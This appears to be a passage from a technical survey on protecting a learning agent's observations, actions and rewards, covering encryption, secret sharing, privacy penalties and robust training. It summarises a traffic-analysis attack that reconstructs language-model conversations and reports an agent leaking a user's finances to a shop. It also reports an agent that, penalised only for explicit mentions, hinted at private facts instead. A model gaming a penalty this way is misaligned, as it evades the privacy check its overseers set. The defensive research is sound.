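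Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic in *NetEcho*. They found full defences in only one of the seven common ways of building a language-model application that they examined. Their attacker uses the victim's application to collect thousands of conversations with their traffic patterns, then gives a language model the closest matches to help it reconstruct the victim's conversation. On medical and legal data, the attack recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation. This attacker knows much more about its target than one who only listens, but anyone who can sign up for a public application could collect the same kind of data.

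### Keeping rewards on the device

An owner can avoid the risk of interception by not sending the reward. If the corridor robot detects when it reaches cell 4 and learns on its own computer, no reward crosses a network. The robot then needs enough computing power to learn, and the owner can't easily pool rewards from several robots or monitor performance from elsewhere.

Robots that learn together can share totals without revealing their individual data. *Privacy-Engineered Value Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this with *additive secret sharing*. Suppose three robots want to add up their rewards, and one has a reward of 10. It splits the 10 into three random-looking pieces, such as 37, 85 and 88, which add up to 210 and leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 100. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other robots, and they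 do the same with their rewards. Each robot then announces only the sum of the pieces it holds. Adding the three sums and taking the remainder again gives the total reward, but no robot learns another's reward. In the paper, agents use this method to add up quantities that they need for training but that would otherwise reveal their private experience.

Secret sharing protects the robots from one another, but an eavesdropper who intercepted all the pieces could put them back together. The robots would therefore still need to encrypt their messages.

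### Learning from data the server can't read

An owner may want to run the learning on a powerful server without revealing the data to it. *Homomorphic encryption* lets the server add and multiply encrypted numbers to get an encrypted result that only the owner can decrypt. With ordinary encryption, the server would have to decrypt the data before using it.

Suh and Tanaka (2020), in *SARSA(0) Reinforcement Learning over Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, applied this to SARSA, a method that learns action values. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and choosing action a′ in the next state s′, the agent updates its estimate to

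Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate. Suppose the corridor robot estimates that moving right from cell 2 is worth 7. It makes the move, receives −1 and reaches cell 3, where it plans to move right again. It values that next move at 10, which is discounted to 9. With α = 0.5, the new estimate for moving right from cell 2 is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−1 + 9) = 7.5. The server can calculate this without decrypting the reward or either estimate. The robot then decrypts the result and chooses its next action. Suh and Tanaka demonstrated the approach on a pole-balancing task, after modifying SARSA to cope with the delays that encryption causes.

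Choosing the best action is harder to hand over to a server, because it means finding the largest of several numbers. Suh and Tanaka (2025), in *Efficient Implementation of Reinforcement Learning over Homomorphic Encryption*, note that such comparisons are difficult on encrypted data. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, requires this comparison at every update. The owner could decrypt the numbers and compare them each time, but this defeats much of the purpose of using a server.

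Their solution is *Z-learning*, which avoids comparisons by penalising the agent for departing from a fixed exploratory policy. It learns the "desirability" Z of each state. If C is the cost of a move and λ sets the strength of the penalty, the update is

Z(s) ← (1 − α)Z(s) + α exp(−C/λ)Z(s′)

If the owner calculates exp(−C/λ) before encrypting it, the server only has to add and multiply. Suppose every move in the corridor costs 1, λ is 1, and the robot explores by moving left or right equally often. The desirabilities of cells 1 to 4 settle at about 0.008, 0.037, 0.19 and 1. The owner can then decrypt them and tell the robot to move toward higher numbers. Suh and Tanaka's simulated grid-world agent learned with an acceptable error. However, the method requires an environment without chance and a task without discounting, so it wouldn't suit a robot with a faulty motor.

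The encryption scheme also adds small errors to every result. *Encrypted Value Iteration and Temporal Difference Learning over Leveled Homomorphic Encryption* (Suh and Tanaka, 2021) proves a limit on the effect of these errors when the environment dynamics are known, and reports little effect in simulations of three learning methods.

Some schemes protect only part of the data. The DQN agent in *Reinforcement Learning on Encrypted Data* (2021) learns from encrypted states but receives unencrypted rewards, which an eavesdropper could read. This might suit a hospital whose patient records are more sensitive than the rewards.

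Secret sharing can also support learning on hidden data. In *Privacy-Preserving Multi-Party Contextual Bandits* (2019), several parties hold random pieces of the data and together learn which actions earn the most reward, though no party can read the data on its own.

The main drawback of protecting the signals is slower computation. *Evaluating Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in Critical Infrastructures* (2021) measured training and prediction with secret sharing and found both about 350 times slower on an ordinary processor, with an even larger slowdown on graphics processors. At that rate, an hour of training would take about two weeks, and a robot that makes 15 decisions per second would need a network that normally responds in less than 0.2 milliseconds. The test used a time-series classifier, so it is only a rough guide to the slowdown in reinforcement learning. Suh and Tanaka argue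 that homomorphic encryption is better suited to learning than to control, because an owner can wait longer for a policy than a moving robot can wait for its next command.

### Limiting what actions reveal

Even if observations and rewards never leave the device, the actions may reveal them. In *adaPARL* (Taherisadr, Stavroulakis and Elmalaki, 2023), a learning agent on a phone chooses the temperature of a house according to what the occupant is doing. It sends only the chosen temperature to a cloud service, which has to decrypt it to control the heating, so an eavesdropper inside the service can record every action. By sorting the temperatures into groups, the eavesdropper identified a simulated occupant's activity 86% of the time, including when the person was asleep or out.

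The researchers measured the leak by *mutual information*, the amount that one variable reveals about another:

I(a; s) = Σ p(s, a) log₂ [p(s, a) / (p(s)p(a))]

If an occupant divides their time equally between four activities and the agent uses a different temperature for each, the action reveals 2 bits, enough to identify the activity. If the agent always chooses the same temperature, the action reveals nothing about the activity. In the simulations, the leak reached about 1.45 bits.

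Their method, adaPARL, reduces the agent's reward if the leak reaches a limit λₜ:

r′ = r if I(a; s) < λₜ, and (1 − ζ)r − ζI(a; s) otherwise

The owner chooses ζ, a number between 0 and 1, to set the importance of privacy. The limit on the leak, λₜ, differs from person to person. adaPARL fits a curve to the leak so far, predicts the maximum leak, and sets λₜ at a percentage of that maximum, such as 80%. The agent can therefore learn what someone likes before the penalty begins.

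Taherisadr and colleagues also tested the method on 15 people watching lectures. The agent could offer a break, switch between a laptop and a virtual-reality headset, or change the material. The private state was a combination of alertness, fatigue and vertigo. The table compares adaPARL with a method that replaces half of the actions with random ones.

| Application | Method | Eavesdropper's accuracy | Cost to the user |
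|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | Random actions | About 65% | Comfort score varies by more than 1 |
| Heating | adaPARL | About 50% | Comfort score varies by up to 1 |
| Lectures | Random actions | About 60% | Quiz performance falls by about 60% |
| Lectures | adaPARL | 44% | Quiz performance falls by 15% |

The table gives the standard deviation of the comfort score, which runs from −3 (very cold) to 3 (very hot). adaPARL was clearly better than random actions, but an eavesdropper who is right about half the time still learns a lot about someone's day.

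The limit on mutual information was also a poor guide to the eavesdropper's accuracy. In the lecture experiment, the eavesdropper was least accurate, at 36%, for the participant with the loosest limit, 1.16 bits. The participant with the tightest limit, 0.89 bits, was one of the two easiest to infer, at 49%. The formula also compares each action only with the state at that moment, but a whole night of temperature settings might make someone's bedtime obvious even if no single setting reveals much.

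### Agents that act the same whatever their secret

A language-model agent can reveal a secret in many more ways than a thermostat can. *Indistinguishable Agents* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy cheap gardening gloves and mentions that their pension fund has collapsed. The agent tells the shop that the customer has financial difficulties, though it doesn't mention the pension. Encryption can't prevent this, because the shop has to read the agent's messages.

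The paper's training method, TWAIN, works as follows:

1. Write a second version of the user's message with the same request but different private details, such as a small side business instead of the collapsed pension.
2. Have the agent attempt the task several times with each version.
3. Show another language model, the *distinguisher*, everything the shop received, and ask which private details fit better.
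4. Reward the agent for completing the task, minus a penalty for how strongly the shop's view points to the true version.

If V is everything the shop received, the penalty depends on the log-likelihood ratio

ℓ = log P(V | true version) − log P(V | other version)

In the gardening example, ℓ was 3.37, meaning that the distinguisher considered the shop's view about 29 times as likely with the true details. The training reward is

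success − w × min(max(ℓ, 0), κ)

Here w sets the importance of privacy, and κ limits the penalty so that one very revealing conversation doesn't dominate training.

The researchers tested the method on 128 shopping tasks in which a shop assistant asked about the customer and recommended suitable products only after hearing some of the customer's requirements. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the "advantage" of a language model that took no part in training. An advantage of 0% means the model could only guess which version was true, and 100% means it was always right.

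| Agent | Tasks completed | Observer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.6% | 80.9% |
| Trained only to complete tasks | 87.7% | 91.0% |
| Private details removed from its input | 35.2% | 1.2% |
| Penalised only for revealing search queries | 91.2% | 86.3% |
| TWAIN | 83.8% | 3.1% |

Training only for task success made the leak worse. TWAIN almost eliminated it but lowered the task completion rate by about four percentage points. In another test, the researchers penalised the agent only for explicitly mentioning private facts. The agent hinted at those facts instead, so the observer's advantage was still 50.8%.

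TWAIN was less effective when the agent had to write a message to someone. The observer's advantage fell from 59.1% to 19.4%, and the messages were slightly less helpful. Information can also build up over time, as when the observer's advantage rose from 4.5% to 9.4% across eight shopping sessions. All the tasks were simulations, and the researchers trained each agent only once. The shop assistant asked a scripted question, but a real one could ask follow-up questions.

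TWAIN needs a list of the facts to hide and a second version of each task. An owner might use a similar method to hide a robot's private aims, but only if those aims aren't obvious from the task itself. Deception and differential privacy, which are meant to hide rewards more directly, have had mixed results.

### Training against altered observations

Robust training makes an agent harder to mislead in the active stage of an attack, but it doesn't stop an eavesdropper in the passive stage from recording the signals, copying the policy and inferring what the owner wants.

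*State-adversarial regularisation* is one form of the penalty that protected some of the safe controllers. During training, the agent maximises

expected return − c × Σₛ max D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

The maximum covers every altered observation ŝ within ε of the true one, D measures the difference between the two sets of action probabilities, and c sets the weight of the penalty. For DQN, which has no action probabilities, the penalty applies if an altered observation could give another action a higher value than the agent's usual choice. Checking every alteration would take too long, so training either searches for one that causes a large change or calculates an upper limit on the change.

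Suppose the corridor robot's camera has two pixels, with brightness x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.4, and an attacker can change each pixel by 0.1. The table compares two networks that both favor moving right. A positive preference means right, and a logistic function converts the preference into a probability.

| Preference for right | Before attack | After attack | Probability of right |
|---|---|---|---|
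| 3x₁ − 4x₂ | 0.5 | −0.2 | Falls from 62% to 45% |
| 2x₁ − 2x₂ | 0.6 | 0.2 | Falls from 65% to 55% |

The second network has a smaller penalty, so training favours it, and the attack no longer reverses its ranking of the actions. This training helps whether the attacker computes the perturbation on the robot's own network or on a surrogate. Encryption can't detect someone tampering with the scene in front of the camera, but this training also helps there if the change in the image is small.

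The penalty covers only changes up to the ε used in training. It can also make the agent too insensitive to small but important differences, such as the position of a distant ball. Regularisation halved one safe controller's ordinary reward.

### Which measure protects which signal

The table shows whether each measure protects a signal against reading, alteration or both. "Reading" includes inferring a signal from other information.

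| Measure | Observation | Action | Reward | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated encryption | Both, in transit | Both, in transit | Both, in transit | Sizes and timing remain visible |
| Padding and constant-rate sending | Reading from sizes and timing | Reading from sizes and timing | Reading from sizes and timing | Extra traffic and delay |
| Learning and acting on the device | Both, unless the attacker gets into the device | Both on the network, but movements remain visible | Both, unless the attacker gets into the device | Requires a more powerful device |
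| Homomorphic encryption or secret sharing | Reading by the server | Reading by the server, if encrypted | Reading by the server, if encrypted | Slow; limits the choice of algorithm |
| Mutual-information penalty | Reading of the private state through actions | Neither | Neither | Less useful actions |
| Indistinguishability training | Reading of chosen secrets through behaviour | Neither | Not tested | Requires paired tasks; some loss of performance |
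| Deceptive behaviour | Neither | Neither | Reading through behaviour, in some tests | Lower reward; may fail against an observer who expects it |
| Robust training | Harm from small alterations | Neither | Neither | May reduce normal performance |
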